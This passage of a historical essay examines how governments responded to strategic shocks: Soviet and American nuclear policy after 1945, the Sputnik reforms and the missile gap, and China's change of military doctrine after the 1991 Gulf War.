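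The Soviet Union changed the funding and organisation of its atomic project within weeks of Hiroshima, but Stalin's public statements denied that there was anything to respond to. His *Answers to the Questions Posed by A. Werth* (1946), given to a British newspaper correspondent that September, dismissed atomic bombs as a means of frightening "those who have weak nerves" and denied that they could decide a war. Statements are usually the first and easiest response to a shock, but an observer relying only on Stalin's would have concluded that Hiroshima had changed nothing.

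Part of this was bluff. Stalin expected the Americans to use their atomic monopoly to extract concessions, and he thought any sign of fear would invite more pressure. In private he called his policy "tenacity and steadfastness". He told the correspondent Alexander Werth that the monopoly could not last long.

Stalin's generals, however, had to treat a similar view as military science. In February 1942, after the Germans had failed to take Moscow, Stalin declared that surprise would no longer decide the war. The outcome would now depend on "constantly operating factors", better known as permanently operating factors: the strength of the rear, the morale of the army, the quantity and quality of its divisions, its weapons, and the organising ability of its commanders.

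The Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Politics and Doctrinal Differences Among the Soviet Military Elite* (1955), an American intelligence study of Soviet publications, shows how this remark by Stalin became doctrine. He had said only that the Germans had lost the advantage of surprise after seven months of fighting, which was true. Through constant repetition after the war, the remark came to mean that surprise could bring only temporary success. Soviet writers added the idea of "active defense", in which an army first wears the enemy down and then counterattacks, and they described the disastrous retreat of 1941 as an example of it. An officer who argued that a surprise atomic attack might decide a war would have contradicted Stalin and reopened the question of who was to blame for 1941.

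Stalin's view of the bomb was defensible while the Americans had few bombs. Holloway finds that in 1950 Soviet and American planners imagined much the same war, in which the United States would bomb Soviet cities but fail to defeat the Soviet Union, and Soviet armies would advance into Europe and the Middle East. The Soviet armed forces adapted to that prospect by strengthening their air defences and restructuring their ground and air forces, and Stalin invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines. Posen expects worried civilian leaders to push reluctant soldiers into a new doctrine, but Stalin, who drove the bomb project to completion, was the main obstacle to rethinking how to use the weapon or survive it.

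Stalin died in March 1953. That October, an article in *Military Thought*, a restricted-circulation journal, said that new weapons had made the danger of surprise attack more acute. Marshal Vasilevsky, one of the most senior Soviet soldiers, still denied in May 1954 that surprise could be decisive. In March 1955, Marshal Rotmistrov of the tank troops said openly that it could be decisive under certain conditions. Two months later, Lieutenant General Shatilov attacked the idea of active defense.

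The revisers gave nuclear weapons as their reason, but Stalin's death could also explain the change. The Soviet Union tested its first hydrogen device five months after he died, and Holloway finds the two causes hard to separate. Most likely Stalin's death made the debate possible and the new weapons became its subject. The change was also incomplete. The CIA (1959) noted that military writers were still repeating Stalin's formula in 1955 and still denied that weapons of mass destruction alone could beat a strong, well-prepared opponent.

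### An American monopoly with few bombs

Some Americans soon saw that the bomb might change the purpose of armed forces. In 1946 Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, argued that their main task had been to win wars and must now be to prevent them. No defence could stop every bomber, and a single bomb that got through could destroy a city. A country's safety therefore depended on being able to strike back after an attack, so that no enemy would gain by starting one. This idea is the core of what people later called deterrence.

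American forces were far from what Brodie described. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. They were stored in pieces, and a team of some forty men needed about two days to assemble one. The Air Force had only about thirty bombers adapted to carry them. Strategic Air Command, created in March 1946 to deliver the bombs, was also badly trained. In January 1949 its new commander, Curtis LeMay, ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, at night and from high altitude. He later wrote that not one aircraft finished the mission as planned.

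Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, to signal that the United States might defend Western Europe with atomic weapons, but the bombers he sent could not carry them. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The war plan of that December therefore assumed that the Allies would lose most of Western Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and fight their way back as they had in 1944.

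### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. A new international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from mining onward, and would inspect the rest. No country could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its own bombs, but only once the system was working. The Soviet Union instead proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying all existing ones before discussing enforcement.

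Each government asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own project while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the Americans to destroy their bombs with no way to check what Beria was doing. The UN commission approved the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect.

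Better diplomacy might have helped a little, since Washington and Moscow never discussed the substance of the problem between Hiroshima and the opening of these talks. But Stalin's crash programme was already ten months old when the talks opened, and his government ordered a copy of the American bomb a week after Baruch spoke. The physicist Niels Bohr had hoped that frankness with Stalin about the bomb might lead to cooperation. Holloway began his research sympathetic to Bohr but became convinced that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway.

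### The Soviet test as a second shock

American air samples revealed the Soviet atomic test within weeks, and Truman announced it on 23 September 1949. According to War on the Rocks, he had once thought the Soviets would "never" build a bomb. The CIA had forecast a Soviet bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably in mid-1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) records that the agency last circulated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

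Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, writes that the people with the most access to secrets tended to make the least accurate forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, told the Senate in 1945 that a secret Soviet effort would probably take 15 to 20 years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, writing for the public in 1946, estimated five. Groves knew that he had secured 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he knew how much industry a bomb required. Gordin thinks Groves was right that uranium and industry would be the main obstacles. But Groves mistakenly judged the Soviet economy by what it could do in normal circumstances, when Stalin could force it to put the bomb ahead of everything else.

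The CIA had better evidence about the Soviet bomb program than it used. In January 1947, a source in a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in East Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only three to five tons a year, and calcium of that purity had no use on such a scale except in making uranium metal. Analysts calculated that the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month. They then discounted the figure because, according to prewar geological surveys, the Soviet Union did not have the ore.

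### The hydrogen bomb, NSC-68 and Korea

American scientists had been working since the war on a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off a far larger explosion, but they had no workable design. The government's scientific advisers opposed a crash effort, some because they thought the bomb would be a weapon of genocide. Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950. The Soviet test best explains the timing, though it also gave Edward Teller, who had long wanted to build the weapon, a much better argument.

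Truman's decision in turn shocked the Soviet leadership. Soviet physicists had recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, but Beria, busy with the first atomic test, had done nothing. After newspapers reported Truman's announcement, Beria asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end of February 1950.

The American test of November 1952 changed Soviet plans much less than the earlier American announcement had. The explosion was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but Soviet officials could not measure its power and were not certain that it was a hydrogen explosion. By 1954 they could collect debris from American tests, and the series that spring seems to have prompted the search that led to their own high-yield design, which they tested in November 1955.

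Truman had also asked for a study of what the Soviet test meant. NSC-68, the resulting paper of April 1950, was written mainly by Paul Nitze of the State Department. It predicted that by 1954 or 1955 Soviet forces would be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack on American territory, and it called for a rapid build-up of conventional and nuclear forces. Truman asked what the build-up would cost before approving the paper. He had been holding defence spending to about $13 billion a year and had kept to that limit even after the Soviet test.

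The Soviet test had already led to NSC-68, a plan for American rearmament, when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Truman adopted the plan as policy in September, and by 1953 the defence budget had tripled. The Korean War explains this increase better than the Soviet test does. Some of the money paid for the war itself, and much of the rest went to rearmament that Congress would have been unlikely to fund in peacetime.

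Holloway's evidence suggests that the bomb did not embolden Stalin to back the North Korean invasion, so the invasion is not a reason to treat the Soviet test as the main cause. Almost four weeks after the test, the Soviet leadership told the North Koreans not to attack. When Stalin changed his mind in January 1950, he had enough plutonium for only two more bombs, and the communist victory in China seems to have mattered more to him.

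American strategy changed again in October 1953, when President Eisenhower adopted what he called the New Look. It was a major shift toward relying on the threat of nuclear retaliation, and he made it mainly because he thought the cost of the conventional forces of the Korean years was damaging the economy. By then the United States had enough bombs to make the threat serious. According to the National Security Archive (2020), the stockpile had reached 720 in Truman's last year.

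### The race with Germany

The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 because it had rushed to build a bomb during the war, fearing that Germany would build one first. But Germany had decided in 1942 against a serious effort, because a bomb would come too late to affect the war and the army needed the materials and workers. Holloway cites an estimate that the German project involved about 1,000 people in total. Werner Heisenberg, its leading physicist, was still unclear about how much uranium a bomb needed when he heard the news of Hiroshima.

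*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, uses this history as a warning about AI and calls the Manhattan Project a mistaken sprint. The project cost 0.4 per cent of American national income in 1944. There was no German bomb for it to deter, and it brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner and gave Soviet spies something to steal. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later regretted it deeply.

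The article concedes the most important reply, that the scientists were right to start work, given what they knew in 1942. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the atom, and nobody outside Germany could be sure what had followed. If the Americans had waited for proof while Germany built a bomb, Hitler would have had the only one.

Another reply is that the race with Germany explains less than the story of Einstein's letter suggests. According to The Irish Times, the decisive spur was the MAUD report, which persuaded the Americans that a bomb was feasible. This only partly supports the reply, because the British also wanted a bomb out of fear of Germany. But it does suggest that somebody would have built one before long. In 1941, Soviet physicists worked out without help from spies that a bomb might need only about ten kilograms of uranium.

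The critics have a stronger case about the end of the war. By late 1944 Allied investigators in Europe had found good evidence that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for that reason, but almost nobody else did. By then the project was hard to stop and the bomb could be used against Japan, so better intelligence about Germany would probably have had to arrive by 1942 or 1943 to make much difference.

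### What four years of monopoly bought

The American monopoly on the bomb did not make Stalin more accommodating, as American officials had hoped it would. At the first postwar meeting of foreign ministers, in London in September 1945, the Soviet side was more stubborn than before. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had the bomb. The monopoly gave American leaders the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. It probably also made Stalin more careful to keep his provocations short of war, though he had little wish for war so soon after 1945.

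The American monopoly on the atomic bomb was not a decisive strategic advantage, because the United States had too few bombs and bombers to be sure of winning a war with them. Truman never made an explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union. Holloway describes a later study by a Russian weapons laboratory, which concluded that even the thousand or so bombs the United States had in 1953 could not have won such a war. By 1957 the United States had about 5,000 nuclear weapons, many of them hydrogen bombs, and could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert.

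By then the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs too. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, Eisenhower took care to explain to the Soviet leaders that a country that used such weapons risked destroying itself. Nikita Khrushchev had lost sleep after his first briefing on the weapons. He recalled that he went home from Geneva encouraged, because "our enemies probably feared us as much as we feared them".

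## Sputnik and the reorganisation of American science and defence

At the Geneva summit of July 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the two superpowers let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Khrushchev refused. Later that month the White House announced that the United States would launch a small scientific satellite, which would cross the Soviet Union without permission. The Soviet Union launched one first, putting Sputnik, a 184-pound metal sphere with a radio transmitter, into orbit on 4 October 1957. Within eleven months the United States had new agencies for space and advanced military research, a reorganised Defense Department and a law that funded science teaching. People in Washington had wanted some of these changes for years, although Sputnik is the usual explanation for all of them.

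### A rocket that could reach almost any city

Sputnik mattered mainly because of the rocket that launched it, the R-7, which Soviet engineers had designed as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) to carry a hydrogen bomb. The satellite itself could do little except transmit a radio signal. An object needs a speed of nearly eight kilometres per second to stay in a low orbit, and a warhead fired at another continent needs slightly less. A rocket that can put a heavy satellite into orbit can therefore carry a bomb to almost any city on earth.

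Hitting a city is harder than launching a satellite, because the warhead must survive the heat of re-entry and come down near its target. On the R-7's first successful long flight, in August 1957, the dummy warhead broke up on the way down. Five days after Sputnik, Eisenhower told reporters that nobody could judge the missile's usefulness in war without knowing its accuracy. He admitted that the rocket was very powerful, but said the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota" (Eisenhower, 1957, *The President's News Conference*).

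Few people believed him, but he had good reason to be calm. Ryan and Keeley (2016), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, use CIA records to show that analysts estimated in December 1955 that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that it could do so that year, though they did not know the date. In a 1958 review, the CIA admitted that although it had correctly estimated when the Soviets could launch a satellite, it had never predicted that they would.

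Sputnik's demonstration of Soviet capability surprised the public and most of Congress, but only partly surprised the administration. Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told the National Security Council (1957) on 10 October that Soviet rocketry was more advanced than American officials had thought. Those officials had misjudged the politics more seriously. Richard Bissell of the CIA had urged in 1954 that the United States launch the first satellite for the sake of prestige, and Nelson Rockefeller, a presidential adviser, had warned that the country must not lose the race. Eisenhower nevertheless chose the Navy's Vanguard project, which would not be ready before 1958, over an Army proposal that used an existing rocket and might have been ready a year earlier.

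The case for Vanguard was that it promised better scientific instruments and kept the satellite separate from secret missile work. A peaceful satellite would also help establish that any country could fly satellites over any other, which would later protect American spy satellites. Sputnik set that precedent when it crossed almost every country and none protested. Quarles told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", as quoted in American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*.

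### What Sputnik caused and what it hastened

Eisenhower told the National Security Council that the United States had a good satellite plan and should stick to it. The government did so for about a month. On 3 November the Soviet Union launched a second, much heavier satellite with a dog aboard, and within days the Pentagon told the Army to prepare a launch. In early December the Navy had to postpone its first attempt in front of the world's press. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained to the council that the delay had made the country "the laughing-stock of the whole Free World". The next day the Navy's Vanguard rocket rose about four feet and exploded. The Army put up the first American satellite on 31 January 1958, using a rocket developed from the one it had offered in 1955.

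The Gaither report arrived on 7 November 1957, but it too originated before Sputnik. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the council had authorised a study of fallout shelters and other civil defence on 4 April. The panel, first led by H. Rowan Gaither, widened the question to whether the United States could still deter an attack. It called for more missiles, better protection for bombers and a national shelter programme, at a cost of about $44 billion over five years. Robert Sprague, one of its directors, privately told Eisenhower how few bombers could have taken off on a recent day within the likely warning time.

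Sputnik gave the panel a much more attentive audience. According to the minutes of the National Security Council, Eisenhower said Sputnik had perhaps been helpful. But he also asked whether the panel wanted government controls on the economy, and Dulles warned that the United States could "write off" its European allies if it built shelters that they could not afford. In January 1958 the council asked for more reports. The government sped up its missile programmes and measures to protect the bombers, but never built the shelter network.

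The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) is more plausibly a product of Sputnik. Neil McElroy, who became Secretary of Defense five days after the launch, established it on 7 February 1958. DARPA's *ARPA is born* lists its first subjects as space technology, missile defence and solid rocket fuel. The agency took space projects away from the quarrelling armed services, and without Sputnik McElroy would have had little reason to make this change so soon after taking office. But Van Atta (2008) notes in *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* that the space work moved to NASA within the first year. ARPA survived by taking on other projects, including the computer network from which the internet grew, and Sputnik explains little of the later work that made the agency famous.

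Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA, the civilian space agency, on 29 July 1958. The historian Michael Neufeld, quoted by Defense Media Network, says it was kept civilian because of rivalry between the Army and the Air Force, and because the United States wanted to look peaceful while Soviet propaganda called Americans militarists. NASA took over an aeronautics research body founded in 1915, with about 8,000 employees and several laboratories. Sputnik led the United States to create a national agency within a year, though it would probably have set up some civilian space office anyway once it had satellites in orbit.

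Sputnik had less influence on the Defense Reorganization Act of 6 August 1958. Eisenhower had commanded Army, Navy and Air Force units together in Europe, and had already strengthened the Secretary of Defense's powers in 1953. The new act took the service departments out of the chain of command, so that orders ran from the president and the secretary to the commanders of combined forces. It also created a director of research and engineering who could supervise the services' weapons projects. The Army and the Air Force were each developing an intermediate-range missile, and after Sputnik this duplication looked like a reason the United States had fallen behind. Sputnik therefore gave Eisenhower a stronger argument for a change he already wanted. Congress insisted that service leaders still be able to bring their objections to it directly.

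### Why the education bill passed

The National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower signed on 2 September 1958, provided roughly $1 billion over four years. About $295 million was for loans to college students, and other money paid for graduate fellowships and for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. Congress also raised the National Science Foundation's budget for 1959 to $134 million, almost $100 million more than the year before. Sputnik enlarged an existing effort, as the foundation had been paying for a new school physics course since 1956.

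Bills for general federal aid to schools had failed repeatedly. Southern members feared that the money would come with orders to desegregate, Catholics wanted a share for church schools, and conservatives disliked federal control of teaching. Two Alabama Democrats, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, had long wanted federal aid. Elliott's subcommittee was already holding hearings on student aid in August 1957, and Eisenhower's officials were working on a smaller plan. After Sputnik, Hill and Elliott could present their bill as a defence measure, so members who opposed federal aid to schools had to justify voting against national defence.

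A shock favours plans that are already prepared. Voters and newspapers want action within months, but a law or a rocket takes much longer to design. Anyone who already has a draft, a cost estimate and some allies can offer their plan at once, and there is little time to compare it with anything better. The plan does not have to fit the danger very well. The Gaither panel was worried about the next few years, but a student who took out a loan in 1959 would not be designing missiles until the mid-1960s.

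The shelter programme had also been ready at the right time, but it failed. It would have cost far more than the education bill, Eisenhower doubted that it was worth the money, and Dulles had a strong argument against it. A shock can weaken opposition to a plan, but it doesn't help much if the president remains opposed. Even the education bill lost its scholarships in the House.

### The missile gap

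The costliest mistake that followed Sputnik was the "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union would soon have many more ICBMs than the United States. The estimates fell steadily as evidence came in:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | As many as 500 missiles |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
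| Later analysis | 4 launchers |

The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) calls the early figures for Soviet missiles gross overestimates and blames poor evidence, the impression Sputnik had made, and pressure from defence planners for numbers. Fred Kaplan is harsher in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Air Force analysts had earlier predicted about 500 long-range Soviet bombers, partly because they thought a Moscow factory built them in batches of ten. CIA economists studied the bombers' tail numbers and found batches of five. By Kaplan's account, the Air Force then replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500, because it still assumed the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy that many targets.

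Analysts found no ICBM bases outside the test range, but they could not be sure there were none. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev was boasting about mass production. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that a programme of the predicted size might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, which would have been hard to hide. The bases were missing because the R-7 made a poor weapon. It was enormous, and its very cold fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. In about 1958, Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better missile.

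Self-interest made the error worse. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers, and the Army and Navy, its rivals for funding, gave the lowest. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary who hoped to become president, got some of his alarming information from an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile. But the CIA had no such stake in missile spending and still predicted far too many Soviet missiles, so self-interest cannot be the whole explanation.

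The first successful flight of Corona, a secret American photographic satellite, in August 1960 covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier spy-plane flights together. By the summer of 1961 its pictures had ruled out many suspected missile sites, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, had reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the intelligence estimate of that September, reduced the number of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, though the Air Force still put it at about 50. The same estimate put the number of launchers for shorter-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of Western Europe, so the Soviet missile threat was real but mainly faced America's allies.

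After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, according to Bird and Bird. They think the United States was probably ahead in ICBMs as early as 1959. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. His Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but the following month Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs. The United States had 1,000 Minutemen by 1967.

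The false forecasts were only part of the reason for the build-up. Kennedy had made promises, he faced a crisis over Berlin in 1961, and even the corrected estimate projected rapid growth in Soviet forces from 1962. The Air Force also wanted far more than it got. Gresham reports that the head of Strategic Air Command pressed for a figure of 10,000. Better intelligence probably helped McNamara refuse such requests, but it came too late to make him reconsider whether the country needed a build-up of this size.

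### How far Eisenhower held the line

Sputnik changed the organisation of American defence much more than its strategy. Eisenhower thought that a panicky defence programme could damage the economy it was supposed to protect, and he largely got his way on total spending. National defence cost about $45 billion in the 1957 fiscal year and $48 billion in 1960, an increase that roughly matched inflation and was far smaller than the tripling during the Korean War. Missiles took a larger share of the money after Sputnik, but Eisenhower kept his New Look strategy, which relied on nuclear retaliation.

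Eisenhower was also slow to treat space as a race. In October 1957 his adviser Arthur Larson suggested aiming for the next big achievements, such as a manned satellite or a flight to the moon. Eisenhower replied that the country could not try to beat the Russians at everything. His new science advisers recommended a measured pace in March 1958, and NASA spent only about $400 million in 1960.

Eisenhower did much worse at persuading the public. Some of his best evidence came from secret flights over the Soviet Union. In November 1957 Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but he refused. Disclosure might have ended the flights, but his refusal left Symington and Kennedy free to argue from frightening forecasts. Eisenhower's restraint ended with his presidency. In May 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first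 man in orbit and a CIA-backed invasion of Cuba failed, Kennedy set the goal of landing on the moon. By 1966 NASA was spending nearly $6 billion a year. It took those two humiliations and a new president to secure that money, although it is often counted as part of the response to Sputnik.

### The "Sputnik moment"

A "Sputnik moment" has come to mean a foreign technical achievement that pushes a country into spending more on research and education. Americans have used the comparison for Japanese and Chinese supercomputers and for AI systems such as AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Politicians like it because it turns bad news into a reason for funding and, since everyone knows that Americans reached the moon first, suggests that the effort will succeed.

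The phrase leaves out the missile gap, which came from the same alarm and helped to produce hundreds of missiles. It also suggests that the whole nation panicked, but the pollster Samuel Lubell found no evidence of public hysteria when he interviewed Americans about Sputnik. The alarm was strongest among politicians, journalists and officials, many of whom had something to gain from it.

Declaring a Sputnik moment does not guarantee a response like the one that followed Sputnik. In January 2011 President Barack Obama told Congress that "this is our generation's Sputnik moment" and asked for more spending on medical research, information technology and clean energy. Republicans had just won the House of Representatives on a promise to cut spending. That August, Congress passed a law capping the part of the budget that pays for most federal research, and research funding fell over the next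 two years.

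## The 1991 Gulf War and China's change of doctrine

China took no part in the 1991 Gulf War and neither side threatened it, but the war changed Chinese strategy more deeply than Sputnik had changed American strategy. In January 1993, less than two years after the fighting stopped, China's leaders told their armed forces to prepare for a different kind of war. China then introduced new training programmes, manuals and units, but took more than twenty years to build a command system that suited them.

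### What Chinese officers saw

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990. On 17 January 1991 a US-led coalition began 38 days of air attacks, followed by about a hundred hours of fighting on the ground. The coalition shattered most of the Iraqi army in Kuwait, and 148 US troops were killed in action.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had reason to compare itself with Iraq's defeated military. According to The National Interest's *What Scares China's Military*, Iraq was in some respects better equipped. It flew MiG-29 fighters, while China relied on copies of the much older MiG-21 and still used the MiG-19.

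*China's Post-Cold War Challenges and the Birth of its Current Military Strategy* (Lai, 2016) summarises articles by Chinese specialists who studied how Iraq's air defences had failed. The coalition jammed Iraqi communications on an unprecedented scale and destroyed air-defence command centres with cruise missiles and stealth aircraft, which radar can hardly detect. Iraq's missile batteries could then no longer work together, and their effectiveness fell almost to zero. The batteries used Soviet technology from the 1960s and 1970s, which the Americans knew well. The specialists concluded that Iraq had never learned to improve its defences because it had bought them abroad.

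Chinese analysts also noticed that guided weapons made up only about 8 per cent of the weapons the coalition used but, by the analysts' figures, destroyed 40 per cent of the most valuable targets. They were impressed by how closely the American armed services worked together.

Thirty years later, observers told the South China Morning Post that the war had been a "psychological nuclear attack" on China. Some Chinese engineers were less surprised. During the 1980s they had studied the Falklands War, Israel's air battles with Syria and the American raid on Libya, and warned that ground-based missiles were becoming less effective against aircraft. Their warnings had little influence on strategy until 1991.

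### From the first studies to the new guideline

According to *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity* (Fravel, 2018), the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the PLA, ordered a study of the war in early March 1991, days after the ceasefire. Jiang Zemin, the party's general secretary and the commission's chairman, was an electrical engineer by training. In a December 2002 speech, *Informationize the Army*, he took credit for suggesting the studies. He certainly took part in them, and in June 1991 he told one meeting that China was far behind in weapons and that some of the gaps were growing.

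Later that year the General Staff, which plans the PLA's operations, reported to the commission on the war and called for more research on military strategy. A second report, in January 1992, assessed China's security and was also meant to help the commission choose a strategy.

China sets out its military strategy in a document called a strategic guideline. It names the main opponent and the region where a war would be decided, describes the war the PLA should prepare for, and lays down how to fight it. Fravel counts nine guidelines between 1949 and 2014. The three that applied before and after the Gulf War differed sharply:

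| Guideline | Expected war | Main opponent and region | How to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Surprise Soviet invasion by tanks and airborne troops | Soviet Union, northern border | Hold fixed positions in layers while the country mobilises |
| 1988 | Local wars and military conflicts | Not specified | Not specified |
| 1993 | Local wars "under high-technology conditions" | Taiwan, south-eastern coast | Joint operations by ground, naval and air forces |

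China had turned away from preparing for a total war before the Gulf War. Deng Xiaoping, its dominant leader, had decided by 1985 that the danger of one had receded, and the guideline of 1988 followed from that judgment. StrategyPage's *The 1991 Iraq War Reformed the Chinese Army* (2026) therefore overstates the change when it describes the 1993 guideline as an admission that China had been preparing for the wrong war. The 1988 guideline did not explain how the PLA would fight a small war or what forces it would need, but after the Gulf War the General Staff could answer both questions.

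General Zhang Wannian, the new chief of the General Staff, led the drafting of the guideline in December 1992. He wanted the PLA to have what he called "fists", mobile naval, air and missile units that could reach a crisis quickly. He also wanted "assassin's maces", a few advanced weapons chosen to hold a stronger enemy in check. He kept some older ideas, such as striking only after the enemy has struck and expecting to fight with inferior equipment. Jiang announced the guideline on 13 January 1993 and made it subordinate to economic growth, so military spending would still have limits.

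### Fravel's explanation

Fravel argues that China makes a major change in its military strategy when the conduct of war has shifted significantly and the party's leaders are united. He counts a change as major if it requires the PLA to develop forces it does not have for operations it cannot yet carry out.

States learn how warfare has changed from the latest war involving a great power, or a client armed with a great power's weapons. If that war reveals a gap between a state's forces and those it would need in a future war, the state has a strong reason to respond, even if nobody is threatening it. Poorer countries that are trying to catch up should watch most closely, because they cannot afford to spend money on the wrong forces.

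The second condition, unity among party leaders, matters because the PLA is the army of a party. Its senior officers are also senior party members, so united leaders can let them write strategy without fearing a coup or a plan that conflicts with party policy. Divided leaders draw the army into their quarrel, and officers spend their time on political campaigns and proving their loyalty. Posen expects civilians to force change on reluctant soldiers, but in Fravel's account the soldiers want change and divisions among politicians delay it.

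He uses this to explain the 22 months between the war and the new guideline. In June 1989 the PLA had killed protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. The party's leaders then split over whether Deng's economic reforms had caused the unrest, and they could not agree on economic policy at their main meetings in 1990 and 1991. Investigators found that 111 PLA officers had breached discipline, and 21 went before courts martial, including a general who had refused to enforce martial law. The half-brothers Yang Shangkun and Yang Baibing gained control of many military appointments and fell out with more professionally minded commanders.

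Early in 1992 Deng toured southern China to rally support for his reforms, and by the summer he had won. At the party congress in October, Yang Shangkun retired and Yang Baibing lost his military posts. The new Central Military Commission began work on a guideline within weeks and finished it in about two months. This speed suggests that the officers had known for some time what they wanted, which supports Fravel's argument.

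The seven-year delay before the 1980 guideline is better evidence for his theory. General Su Yu began arguing in 1973 that China should stop planning to retreat and lure a Soviet army deep into the country. Chinese officers found support for Su's view in that year's Arab-Israeli war, which DePuy was studying for the US Army. But the party was divided in Mao Zedong's last years and after his death in 1976, and the PLA adopted a forward defence only after Deng had defeated his rival Hua Guofeng.

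Fravel's two conditions correctly predict eight of the nine guidelines. The exception is 1964, when Mao imposed a new strategy himself. Fravel thinks he did so mainly to attack his opponents over economic policy. This record is less impressive than it sounds because party unity is hard to measure, as Fravel admits, and a historian who already knows when strategy changed may find it easier to see unity in those years.

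Lai quotes a passage that fits the theory poorly, from the memoirs of Liu Huaqing, the navy's former commander. Liu recalled that in the early 1990s a commission meeting chaired by Yang Shangkun discussed a General Staff proposal to adjust the guideline and reached "a kind of consensus". Yang thought the matter too secret to pass below the level of the military regions, the PLA's large territorial commands. If Liu remembered correctly, the PLA's leaders partly agreed on a new strategy while the party was still divided. The split may have delayed the announcement and the reforms more than it delayed the thinking behind them.

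### Other possible causes

When the Soviet Union, China's main enemy of the previous two decades, dissolved in December 1991, the PLA had already been studying the Gulf War for nine months, and the 1988 guideline had already shifted planning away from a Soviet invasion. The Soviet collapse cannot explain why the PLA chose joint operations and advanced technology. It mattered more for China's relations with Washington, because China could no longer balance the two superpowers against each other.

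Taiwan is a stronger rival explanation. Liu began work on a long-term plan for the PLA in March 1990, before Iraq invaded Kuwait, and he and his staff already saw the island as a prominent problem. In 1992 the United States agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters. Lai therefore presents the new guideline as a response to an imminent threat that Taiwan would declare independence. Fravel, however, says that China's leaders considered their regional security the "best ever". Both scholars rely on the same speech by Jiang, who said that preventing Taiwanese independence would be the army's top priority for a long time. Their readings conflict less than they seem to, since China's leaders could feel safe from invasion and still worry about Taiwan.

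*China's New Military Strategy*, an earlier article by Fravel for the Jamestown Foundation, gives a new threat and a change in the form of war as two likely reasons for a new guideline. China probably had both in 1993. Taiwan largely determined whom the PLA prepared to fight and where, while the Gulf War determined how. The best evidence for the war's influence is that the General Staff's 1991 report linked the war to the need to rethink strategy, more than a year before the F-16 sale.

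Some officers used the war to argue for what they already wanted, as American naval officers had used Tsushima. In 1975, Liu had called for large warships and an aircraft carrier. After the Gulf War he said, "our past considerations were correct, but a new situation has occurred". Jiang also had a political motive. He had never served in the PLA, had only just won Deng's full support, and needed a strategy of his own to establish his authority. This may explain why he moved quickly in late 1992, but any new strategy would have served that purpose.

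Two later crises probably made it easier for the PLA to get money for plans it already had, but they came too late to have caused the guideline. In 1995 and 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carriers to the area. In May 1999, during the Kosovo War, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens. The United States called the bombing a mistake, but few people in China believed this. The lessons Chinese officers drew from the war itself helped shape a revised guideline in 2004.

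### Why it was easier to learn from someone else's war

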